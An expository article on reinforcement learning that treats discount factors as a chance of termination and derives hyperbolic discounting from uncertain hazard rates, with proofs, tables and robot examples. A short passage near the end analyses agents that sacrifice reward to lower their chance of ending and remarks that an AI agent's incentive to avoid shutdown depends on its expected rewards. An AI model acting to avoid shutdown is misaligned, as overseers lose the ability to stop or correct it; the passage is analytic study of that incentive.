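# Discounting as a chance of termination, and hyperbolic discounting from uncertain hazard rates

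## Background: rewards, discount functions and hazard rates

Discounting means giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones when adding them up. Economists use it to describe saving and borrowing, psychologists to describe impatience, and computer scientists to train programs that learn by trial and error. In the most common form, each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number between 0 and 1, which is the reverse of compound interest.

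Discounting can also be interpreted as a risk of termination. An agent may care equally about early and late rewards but run a fixed risk at every step of being stopped before it can collect them. Under certain conditions, it makes the same choices as an agent that discounts future rewards. If it knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is, the weights it gives to future rewards fall steeply at first and more slowly later. In one standard case, the weights follow a hyperbola, the curve that many psychologists have fitted to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

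### An agent and its rewards

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn to act well from rewards alone. At each time step, the agent takes one action and receives a number, the reward, in response. For example, a hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward might earn 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.

The usual model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each move. The robot's state could be its position and whether it holds a parcel, and its actions could be to move, pick up or wait. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The model fits if the robot finds the main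 corridor blocked one time in ten, whatever happened yesterday. If blockages last for days, the modeller has to include in the state whether the corridor was blocked yesterday.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "with a parcel, head for the ward; without one, head for the pharmacy". That policy is stationary because it does not depend on the time. A robot that refuses new parcels in the last ten minutes of its shift follows a non-stationary policy.

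An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here from picking up a parcel to handing it over. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the user's replies and the chatbot's. Some tasks have a length known in advance (a finite horizon), and others may go on forever.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, each multiplied by a weight for its delay. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A delivery three steps from now then gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and a detour that puts the delivery ten steps away gives 0.349. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the corridor is clear nine times in ten and the robot takes the detour otherwise, the value at the pharmacy door is 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.349, or about 0.69. The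 agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

### Discount factor, discount function and effective horizon

The 0.9 in that example is the discount factor, written γ. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and at γ = 1 it weights all rewards equally. Small changes in γ near 1 have a large effect on the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight and one 500 steps away keeps 0.7%. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps only about 0.003%.

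A discount function d(t) gives the present weight of a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Exponential (or geometric) discounting uses d(t) = γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1+kt), where the positive number k sets how fast the weights fall. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, allow any function that starts at 1 and never rises. They compare these functions by the one-step factor d(t+1)/d(t), the share of its weight that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one more step. For exponential discounting, this factor is γ at every delay. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, it is 1/2 at t = 0 and 10/11 at t = 9, so one more step of delay removes half of the reward's weight at first but only an eleventh nine steps later.

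The effective horizon of an exponential discounter is about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so an agent that earns 1 per step forever has a return of 100, the same as an undiscounted agent that earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then stops. Murphy converts the horizon to clock time. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds, which is a poor choice for a robot whose task takes five minutes.

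The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, since 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, show that ignoring all rewards from step τ onwards loses at most γ^τ/(1−γ) times the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, one must include 459 steps, more than four effective horizons, to keep that loss within 1% of the largest possible return.

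### Hazard rates and survival functions

To treat discounting as a chance of termination, we need two ideas from the statistics of waiting times, such as the time until a death or a machine breakdown. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a process is still running at time t. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the process ends, given that it has not ended yet.

Hazard rates determine survival probabilities, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital buys 1,000 pumps, of which 500 still work after one year, 400 after two and 360 after three. Each year's hazard is the number of pumps that fail that year divided by the number working when it began, which gives 50%, 20% and 10%. The probability that a pump survives all three years is the product of its chances of lasting through each one, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

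In continuous time the division becomes a derivative and the product becomes an integral. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, his lecture notes at Princeton, derives both formulas:

λ(t) = −(d/dt) ln S(t)

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx)

If the hazard is a constant λ, the second formula gives S(t) = e^(−λt), and the process lasts 1/λ on average. The chance of surviving a single step is then e^(−λ). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) treat this probability as the discount factor, γ = e^(−λ), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. A hazard rate of 0.01 per step corresponds to a γ of about 0.99 and a mean lifetime of 100 steps. The rate is close to the chance of ending within one step when both are small, but at λ = 0.5 that chance is 39%, because the rate applies only to the survival probability that remains as the step goes on.

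Rodríguez thinks a constant hazard is probably too simple by itself to be of much use in applications. The human risk of death climbs steeply with age, and the risk of failure in a batch of pumps like the one above drops once the faulty ones have failed. A survival function also need not reach zero. For example, if the event is marriage, some people never marry.

A survival function starts at 1 and never rises, and Moghimi and colleagues require the same of a discount function. Any such discount function can therefore be read as a survival function with an implied hazard rate. For exponential discounting, the hazard is constant at −ln γ. For hyperbolic discounting, it is k/(1+kt), which falls over time. With k = 0.1, the hazard starts at 0.1 per step, halves by step 10 and is below 0.01 by step 100. An agent that believed its hazard would fall this way would discount rewards hyperbolically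 even if it had no impatience. An agent can also arrive at the same curve while believing that the hazard is constant, provided it is unsure how high the hazard is.

### Three reasons to discount

An agent's discount factor, such as γ = 0.99, can reflect a preference for earlier rewards, a risk of termination or an engineering decision, so we can't infer the reason from the value alone.

Pure time preference means caring less about later rewards even when they are certain to arrive. Paul Samuelson's 1937 model gave economics its standard discounting formula, in which a single pure rate of time preference, ρ, determines the discount factor γ = 1/(1+ρ). Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that Samuelson called the assumption that people maximise a discounted sum of utility "completely arbitrary", but economists adopted the model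 almost at once anyway. They use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will happen, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner.

Discounting can reflect the risk that the agent will not be there to collect a later reward. This idea is older than Samuelson's formula. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae argued that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save more, and that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". Dewanto and Gallagher give two examples for machines, engine failure and a person shutting down a robot. They add that a single γ describes such endings well only if the chance of ending does not depend on the state or the agent's actions. Often it does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) covers tasks in which the chance of termination grows with the agent's accumulated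 costs, as when a human overseer loses patience. In these tasks the discount factor has to change with the accumulated cost.

One engineering reason to discount is that sums over an endless future can be infinite. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have an infinite undiscounted total, so the totals cannot rank them. At γ = 0.99 their returns are 100 and 200. Discounting also helps learning methods converge. Many of them start from a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replace it with the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state. Applying this update exactly to every state shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9 a gap of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds, but at γ = 1 there is no such guarantee. A lower γ also reduces the noise that distant rewards bring into the estimates, but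 adds some bias. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this is why people in reinforcement learning often treat the factor as a setting to tune, while economists treat it as a fact about the person.

A discount factor chosen for convenience still changes which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the hospital robot can take a route that always succeeds in 20 steps or one that succeeds 95% of the time in 3. The sure route has the higher expected return at γ = 1 (1 against 0.95), but the lower one at γ = 0.99 (0.82 against 0.92). *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows more generally that when episodes can end early, discounting favours earlier success, and that a designer who cares only about the probability of success can set γ = 1 and still have finite returns. Other designers want the agent to hurry. *Reinforcement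 Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives as one reason for discounting that a preference for early rewards leads an autonomous agent to short paths, which save time and energy.

The three reasons for discounting respond differently to changes in circumstances. If the agent is guaranteed not to be interrupted, the hazard reason disappears, while pure time preference stays the same. If the engineer gets a better learning algorithm, they may well raise γ, which would make no sense if γ represented a real risk of breakdown. Choices observed in a single setting are usually not enough to determine which reason applies.

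### Exponential and hyperbolic curves compared

To compare the shapes of the two curves, the table sets both to one half at a delay of 10 steps, using γ = 0.933 for the exponential curve and k = 0.1 for the hyperbolic one. The last two columns show the fraction of its remaining weight that a reward loses when it is delayed by one more step.

| Delay in steps | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight | Loss from one more step, exponential | Loss from one more step, hyperbolic |
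|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.667 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 6.7% | 0.9% |

Before step 10 the hyperbolic curve lies slightly below the exponential one, and the two would be easy to confuse on a plot of the first 15 steps. At 50 steps the hyperbolic weight is five times the exponential weight, and at 100 steps it is more than ninety times as large. Because the loss in the last column shrinks, a hyperbolic discounter's ranking of two rewards can also change as both draw near, which cannot happen with exponential discounting.

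Moghimi and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the shape of the discount curve changes the best plan. The agent picks one target cell and walks to it. The nearest target gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability after a delay of one step, and the next gives 70 or 0 with equal probability after three steps. A risk-neutral agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 values the first at 20 × 0.8 = 16 and the second at 35 × 0.512 = 17.9, so it chooses the second. One that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values them at 10 and 8.75, so it chooses the first. When the agents are risk-averse, the hyperbolic discounter instead chooses a more distant and safer target than the exponential one does, because it discounts rewards at long delays less.

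These weights can represent the survival beliefs of an agent that does not know when someone will switch it off. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether we would act the same way with one week to live as with ten years. An agent that does not know its end date has to plan for both at once, weighting each by how likely it thinks it is. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 20 after 100 steps. With the exponential weights in the table, the later reward is worth 0.02, so the agent takes the 1. With the hyperbolic weights, it is worth 1.8, so the agent waits, although both sets of weights imply an even chance of lasting ten steps.

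## A fixed chance of ending at each step is the same as a discount factor

With γ = 0.9, the hospital robot values a delivery with reward 1 that is three steps away at 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot did not discount but had a one in ten chance of breaking down for good after each step, the chance that it would still be running three steps from now would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the expected reward from the delivery would also be 0.729. The two calculations agree for any sequence of rewards and any policy, as long as the chance of breaking down doesn't depend on where the robot is or what it does.

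### The theorem and a proof by counting steps

A Markov decision process with bounded rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, … can have either a discount factor or a fixed chance of ending after each step. In the discounted version, the process runs forever and the return is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …. In the mortal version, rewards are not discounted, but after each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good, independently of the states and actions so far. Every policy has the same expected return in both versions, so a policy that is best in one is best in the other, by the same margin.

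To prove it, let N be the last step at which the agent collects a reward, counting from step 0. The agent's total in the mortal version is a sum with a random number of terms, which one can rewrite as a sum over all steps:

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_N = Σ_t 1[N ≥ t] · r_t

Here 1[N ≥ t] equals 1 if the process reaches step t and 0 if it does not. Because the ending is independent of the states and actions, the expected value of each product is the product of the expected values:

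E(1[N ≥ t] · r_t) = P(N ≥ t) · E(r_t)

To reach step t, the process has to continue t times, each time with probability γ, so P(N ≥ t) = γ^t. Adding up the expected reward from each step gives Σ_t γ^t E(r_t), which is the expected discounted return. We can take the expectation of the infinite sum term by term because the expected absolute values of the terms add up to at most R/(1−γ).

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) averages over whole lifetimes instead. Lifetimes follow a geometric distribution: a lifetime ends at step m with probability γ^m(1−γ), since it takes m continuations and then a stop. The reward at step t counts in every lifetime that ends at step t or later, and those lifetimes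 have a total probability of (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t. For t = 3 and γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.1 × (0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 + …) = 0.729 again.

### A proof by adding a terminal state

One can also build the chance of ending into the process by adding a state, "stopped", which gives no reward and which the process never leaves. One then multiplies every original transition probability by γ and assigns the remaining 1−γ to the new state. If the robot originally found the corridor clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1, then at γ = 0.9 these probabilities become 0.81 and 0.09, and the robot breaks down with probability 0.10.

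The undiscounted value V(s) of a state s in this new process is the reward now plus the expected value of the next state. With r(s) for the expected reward and p(s′|s) for the old transition probabilities under the policy, this is

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ p(s′|s) V(s′) + (1−γ) · 0

The last term is zero, which leaves the equation for the discounted value in the old process. The two values are therefore equal, because this equation has only one bounded solution. If it had two, the repeated update from the previous section would leave both unchanged, yet it would also have to shrink the gap between them.

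Dewanto and Gallagher describe the theorem in this form. This form also shows why the agent can ignore how many steps have passed. A robot that has run for 50 steps faces the same transition probabilities as a new one, so a stationary policy is enough.

### Whether the first reward is certain

Textbooks define the geometric distribution in two ways, which makes it easy to be off by one step here. Some count the successes before the first failure, starting from 0, and others count the trials up to and including the first failure, starting from 1. Ribera Borrell and colleagues start from 0 and add up the rewards from step 0 through step N. Dewanto and Gallagher add them up only to step T−1, so their lifetime T must start from 1. Both versions make the first reward certain and give the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

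Mixing the two conventions gives the wrong expected return. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. If the lifetime starts from 0 and the sum stops one step before it, the result is 9. This error does little harm because it multiplies every policy's return by 0.9. If the lifetime starts from 1 and the sum runs through step T, the result is 11, and the weights are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These weights can change a decision. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.05 one step later should take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 0.945. With the faulty weights, the later reward is worth 1.05, so the agent would wait for it.

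Sometimes the risk comes before the first reward, for example when the robot may fail to start. The weights are then γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and policies rank the same as before, as long as no policy can change γ.

### What a discount factor implies about a lifetime

In the mortal version, the agent collects 1/(1−γ) rewards on average, so the effective horizon from the previous section is exactly the agent's mean lifetime. An engineer can therefore check whether a discount factor implies a plausible risk of termination. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a machine that makes one decision per hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 hours. Solving γ^175200 = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998 and a mean lifetime of roughly 56 years. At γ = 0.99, the same machine would last 100 hours on average and have less than a one in five chance of lasting a week.

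Reinhardt and colleagues call geometric discounting "a coarse model of a finite process lifetime" and conclude that discount factors very close to 1 are reasonable in engineering. A designer who nonetheless sets γ = 0.99 for such a machine is very unlikely to be estimating its breakdown risk, and probably has another reason for discounting, such as helping the learning method converge.

### Shapley, Derman and Puterman

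The idea that a chance of ending can act as a discount factor goes back at least to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In these games, two players move at the same time, and their moves determine how much one pays the other and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley required every pair of moves in every state to carry some chance of ending the game.

Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the argument in modern notation. Let s be the smallest chance of ending anywhere in the game and M the largest payment. The expected total that changes hands is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which is M/s. If payments are at most 10 and the chance of ending is at least 5%, this bound is 200. To find the value of the game, one guesses a value for each state, then solves a one-move game in which each outcome pays its immediate payment plus the guessed value of the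 state it leads to. The solutions become the next guesses. Each round shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses to at most 1−s times its previous size, so the guesses converge to a single answer, and each player has a stationary optimal strategy. The argument uses no discount factor, but 1−s does what γ does in the usual proof for discounted problems.

Shapley's setting is more general than the theorem above, since the chance of ending may differ between states and between moves. If that chance is 1−γ everywhere, the game is an ordinary discounted game, and if one player also has no choices, it is a discounted Markov decision process. Shapley required that play must end. The later paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* covers games that go on forever and gives a convergent algorithm for them.

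For decision problems with one agent, Ribera Borrell and colleagues credit Cyrus Derman, who noted in 1970 that a discounted infinite-horizon problem can be treated as one with a random horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, where the theorem is Proposition 5.3.1.

### Any lifetime distribution

The counting proof used the geometric distribution only once, to replace P(N ≥ t) by γ^t. Without that replacement it shows that an undiscounted agent with any random lifetime has the expected return

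Σ_t P(N ≥ t) · E(r_t)

which is the return of an endless process with the discount function d(t) = P(N ≥ t), the probability of surviving to step t. The lifetime must still be independent of the states and actions, and the sum has to be finite.

Any discount function can be read as a survival function, so it implies a distribution over lifetimes. The process ends at step t with probability d(t) − d(t+1). For the hyperbola 1/(1+t), half of all lifetimes end after the first reward, a sixth after the second and a twelfth after the third. If a discount function levels off above zero, that level is the probability that the process never ends.

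Lifetimes can also produce discount curves that are neither exponential nor hyperbolic. Suppose the robot's lease covers between 1 and 10 steps, with each length equally likely. Then d(t) = 1 − t/10. Moving a reward from step 0 to step 1 reduces its weight by a tenth, while moving it from step 8 to step 9 reduces its weight by half. The further away the reward is, the less willing the agent is to accept one more step of delay, which is the opposite of diminishing impatience.

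*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the probability that an agent that has survived to time t will reach τ. With a constant hazard, this ratio is γ^(τ−t), which depends only on the remaining delay. No other hazard has this property, so under any other hazard the value of a state and the best action in it can change as time passes.

Suppose the leased robot can choose between a short job that gives a reward of 1 after one step and a long job that gives a reward of 3 after five. At step 0 the long job is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the short one 0.9, so the robot should take the long job. If the same choice comes up at step 4, the chance of surviving five more steps is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, so the long job is worth 0.5 and the short one 0.83. The best action has changed even though the robot's surroundings have not, and a stationary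 policy cannot include that change. An agent also needs a clock if its hazard is constant but unknown, since every step it survives is evidence that the hazard is low.

### Agents that care about risk

The theorem equates only expected returns. An agent that earns 1 per step and discounts at γ = 0.9 always has a return of exactly 10. If it instead does not discount but has a 10% chance of ending after each step, its total averages 10 with a variance of γ/(1−γ)² = 90, or a standard deviation of about 9.5. Its median total is 7, and it collects only one reward in 10% of cases and more than 30 in about 4%.

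A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average, has no reason to distinguish these cases. A risk-averse agent does, and a standard way to model one is to have it maximise the expected square root of its total. The discounting agent has a sure 10. The mortal agent's expected square root is about 2.86, the same as it would get from a sure total of about 8.2. If both agents are offered a single payment of 9 in place of all their future earnings, the mortal agent should accept and the discounting agent should refuse. A risk-seeking mortal agent would value its uncertain total at more than a sure 10.

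Much depends on where the aversion to risk enters. If the agent takes the square root of each step's reward and then adds up the results, the theorem still holds, because one can treat the square roots as the rewards. Samuelson's discounted sum of utility is of this type. The equivalence fails when the agent is averse to risk in the total. Its aversion then applies to the length of its own life, which the discounted version has replaced by a fixed set of weights. (Risk-sensitive learning methods with general discount functions have to deal with the same problem.)

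Even for a risk-neutral agent, the difference matters when estimating returns from simulated runs. Ribera Borrell and colleagues warn that the equivalence holds only in expectation and that its numerical consequences may need more study. In the example with a steady reward of 1, a long enough discounted run gives 10 every time, whereas with random endings it takes about 9,000 runs to bring the standard error of the estimate down to 0.1. However, random endings remove a bias, because a discounted run has to be cut off at some step, which loses the later rewards, while a run that ends at random with the right probability gives the correct return on average.

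### Endings that depend on states and actions

The counting proof split E(1[N ≥ t] · r_t) into two factors, which requires the ending to be independent of the states and actions. Without that independence, the error from a fixed γ can be large, and sometimes no choice of γ fixes it.

Suppose an agent can hold one of two jobs for the rest of its life. The safe job pays 1 per step with a 5% chance of ending after each step, and the dangerous one pays 1.5 with a 10% chance. The safe job has an expected total of 1/0.05 = 20 and the dangerous one 1.5/0.10 = 15, so an undiscounted agent should choose the safe job. If the agent instead treats the process as endless and applies the same γ to both jobs, it values them at 1/(1−γ) and 1.5/(1−γ), so it prefers the dangerous job at every γ.

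The equation from the terminal-state proof still works if we let γ vary. If the chance of continuing is γ(s,a) in state s after action a, then the value is the reward plus γ(s,a) times the expected value of the next state. Shapley's games already have this structure, and Ribera Borrell and colleagues point to Martha White's 2017 work, which attaches the discount factor to each transition. The problem still has a discounted form, but the discounting is now part of the model of the environment, alongside the transition probabilities.

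Ribera Borrell and colleagues study processes that end when they first reach a set of target states, so their length depends on the policy. They show that the expected return is the expected number of steps times the average reward per step. For the two jobs, this gives 20 × 1 = 20 and 10 × 1.5 = 15. If the chance of ending is 1−γ at every step, the expected number of steps is 1/(1−γ) for every policy, so only the average reward per step matters when comparing policies. Otherwise, a policy can also earn a higher return by making the process last longer.

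This also affects policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its settings in the direction that raises the expected return. Some standard formulas leave out the expected number of steps, treating it as a constant factor that only changes the size of each adjustment. But if the policy affects how long the process lasts, this factor can change a lot during training. In numerical experiments by Ribera Borrell and colleagues, including the correct factor led to markedly faster convergence in most cases.

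Many training tasks already have a natural end, such as when a robot hands over its parcel. A discount factor adds a separate risk of ending. At γ = 0.99, the robot behaves as if it had a 1% chance of being interrupted at every step before it finishes. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* analyzes when this matters for tasks that pay 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the discounted return is γ^H times the probability of success, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can end before step H, the ranking can change, but the discounted return still lies between γ^H times the probability of success and the probability itself. Setting γ to at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep the discounted return within ξ of that probability. For episodes of up to 100 steps and a difference of at most one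 percentage point, γ would be about 0.9999.

### An agent that can lower its own hazard

The two jobs have fixed dangers, but an agent may also be able to spend effort on extending its life, as when a robot stops work for maintenance. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 10% chance of ending after each step. It can give up its reward for three steps to lower that chance to 5% from then on.

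If the mortal agent carries on as before, it expects to earn 1/0.10 = 10. If it accepts the offer, it earns nothing for three steps, during which the old hazard still applies. It survives them with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and can then expect to earn 1/0.05 = 20, so the offer is worth 0.729 × 20 = 14.58 and the agent should accept it.

The discounting agent has γ = 0.9 and its process never ends. Without the offer, its return is also 10. If it accepts, it loses three steps of reward and then earns 1 per step with the same γ, because its discount factor is part of its preferences, which maintenance can't change. Accepting is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so it should decline. Before the offer, the two agents assigned the same value to every policy.

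The discounting agent would not give up even one step of reward to lower the hazard. The mortal agent would give up as many as six steps to lower it to 5% (0.9⁶ × 20 = 10.6, which is more than 10), and it would give up three steps for any cut that brings the hazard below 7.3%. The agents also disagree about taking on more danger. If someone offers to raise the reward to 1.2 per step in return for a 15% chance of ending at each step, the mortal agent refuses because 1.2/0.15 = 8 is less than 10, while the discounting agent accepts because 12 is more than 10. The timing of the first risk did not affect the ranking of policies when the hazard was fixed, but it now changes the size of the gain. If the agent may stop before its first reward, giving up three steps for a 5% hazard is worth 13.9, against 9 for carrying on, so the gain is 54% instead of 46%.

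A longer life is better for the agent only if its rewards are positive. With a reward of −1 per step, the mortal agent expects a total of −10 at a hazard of 10% and −20 at 5%, so it would do better with a shorter life. This matters for controllers that minimise costs, such as those of Reinhardt and colleagues, where termination stops costs from accumulating. The theorem holds whatever the sign of the rewards, as long as nothing the controller does affects when the process ends. If the controller could cause a breakdown, it might do so to avoid further costs. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the return of every policy equally in the endless discounted process, but if an agent can influence when its life ends, the constant can make continuing better than stopping. An AI agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends in the same way on the rewards it expects from continuing.

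### Belief or preference

For a risk-neutral agent that can't affect when it ends, γ = 0.9 fixes every trade-off between earlier and later rewards, whether the discount comes from a chance of ending at each step, from caring less about the future, or from both. For example, if an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step out of pure time preference and has a 5.3% chance of ending after each step, its overall factor is 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.9. In a fixed environment, it acts the same as an agent with γ = 0.9 for only one of these reasons.

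An offer to halve the hazard can distinguish the three agents. For the mixed agent, the overall factor would rise to 0.925 and the value of a steady reward of 1 would rise from 10 to 13.3. If the agent must first go three steps without reward, that value falls to 9.7, so it declines the offer, while the purely mortal agent accepts. The mixed agent would accept at most two unpaid steps, the mortal agent six, and the purely discounting agent none. Reinforcement learning agents are often mixed, because a program that trains with γ = 0.99 on a task that can end badly learns to avoid the bad ending and also discounts future rewards.

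How much an agent will give up to be safer measures how much of its discounting comes from a risk it thinks it can reduce. A refusal to give up anything is harder to interpret, because the agent may have a pure time preference or may believe that nothing it does will change its chance of ending at each step.

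## An unknown hazard rate gives hyperbolic discounting

A robot that has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step should weight a reward t steps away by 0.9^t. A hospital that has just bought a new model of robot may have good reason to think the chance is the same at every step, without knowing whether it is 10% or 0.1%. No single discount factor γ describes that belief, so a planner has to compute a survival curve for each possible hazard rate and average the curves. The average has a different shape from the individual curves.

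### The premises of Sozou's model

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) derives hyperbolic discounting from an unknown hazard rate, using a model with four premises. First, a future reward may fail to arrive because the agent dies first or the reward disappears. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) give the examples of an animal that dies before it can reproduce and a competitor that eats the food. Second, the hazard rate λ is constant over time. Third, the agent does not know λ but has a hazard prior p(λ) over its possible values. Fourth, the agent is risk-neutral, so it values a 60% chance of a reward at 60% of the reward.

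*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* restates the model as two assumptions: the believed probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and the value of the reward equals its expected value. The second assumption means that the model includes no dislike of waiting itself. On this account, a person who discounts steeply believes that the chance of getting a reward falls quickly with delay, and k measures how quickly.

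If the agent knew λ, it would weight a reward at delay t by e^(−λt). Since it does not, it weights the reward by the overall probability that it arrives, which is the average of these curves under the prior:

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

The same average applies to whole sequences of rewards. Suppose that the environment draws λ from the prior at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed, and that the agent does not observe it. Fedus and colleagues show that every policy's expected undiscounted return from the start of the episode then equals its expected return in the same process without hazard, discounted by d(t). As with a known hazard, this requires that the agent's actions do not affect λ and that the totals are finite.

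### Which prior gives which curve

Sozou's best-known case uses an exponential prior with mean k:

p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

This prior favours low rates. It puts 63% of the probability below k and only 5% above 3k. Substituting it into the average gives

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

The integral of e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is 1/c, so

d(t) = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

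This is exactly the hyperbola, and its k is the average hazard rate that the agent expects at the start.

The exponential prior belongs to a larger family, the gamma distributions, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) and whose mean is α/β. Multiplying this density by e^(−λt) only replaces β by β + t, so the integral is the ratio of the two normalising constants, β^α/(β+t)^α. This gives

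d(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

Setting α = 1 and β = 1/k gives back the hyperbola. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) hold the mean hazard fixed and vary the shape α. As α grows, the prior narrows around its mean and the curve approaches an exponential. They note that the general formula is the "generalized hyperbola" that economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed to describe people's choices.

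Sozou also considered a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and some maximum m is equally likely. The average is then

d(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt)

The table compares five priors that all have a mean hazard of 0.1 per step.

| Hazard prior | Discount function | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 50 steps | Weight at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 0.1 | e^(−0.1t) | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
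| Gamma, α = 2, β = 20 | (1 + t/20)^(−2) | 0.444 | 0.082 | 0.028 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | (1 − e^(−0.2t))/(0.2t) | 0.432 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + 0.1t) | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| Gamma, α = 0.5, β = 5 | (1 + t/5)^(−0.5) | 0.577 | 0.302 | 0.218 |

All five curves initially fall at 0.1 per step, because the initial rate is the mean of the prior, which is the same for all five. The weights at long delays depend on how much probability the prior puts on rates close to zero. The exponential prior gives a 1% chance to rates below 0.001, the uniform prior 0.5%, and the gamma prior with α = 2 only 0.02%. This is why the uniform curve, which lies below the α = 2 curve at 10 steps, is well above it at 100, even though the uniform prior is narrower. An agent's plans for the distant future therefore depend on its prior over rates near zero, about which it probably has the least evidence.

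### A uniform prior over the discount factor

The hyperbola also appears if we start from γ, the chance of surviving one step, and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving t steps is then

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1+t)

The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the hyperbola with k = 1. A uniform prior on γ = e^(−λ) is equivalent to the exponential prior on the hazard rate λ with mean 1, because the probability that λ exceeds x ≥ 0 is the probability that γ is below e^(−x), which is e^(−x). The density (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) for γ gives the hyperbola for any other k > 0. For k = 0.1 the density is 10γ⁹, and the average chance of surviving the first step is 10/11.

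In this version, an agent that has survived t steps believes it has a (t+1)/(t+2) chance of surviving the next one. That chance rises from 1/2 at the start to 2/3 after one step and 99/100 after 98 steps.

A uniform prior over γ implies even odds that the process ends after the first step, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Those odds would be implausible for a hospital robot, for example. A uniform prior over λ expresses a different belief and gives a different discount curve. An agent that has no information about its hazard rate therefore still needs a prior, and the choice of prior affects its decisions.

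### The average hazard falls among survivors

Suppose the hospital buys 1,000 robots. Half have a hazard rate of 0.1 per step, the other half have a rate of 0.001, and nobody can tell them apart. The table shows the expected number of each kind still running over time.

| Step | Robots left with rate 0.1 | Robots left with rate 0.001 | Average hazard among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0505 |
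| 10 | 184 | 495 | 0.0278 |
| 20 | 68 | 490 | 0.0130 |
| 50 | 3 | 476 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0 | 452 | 0.0010 |

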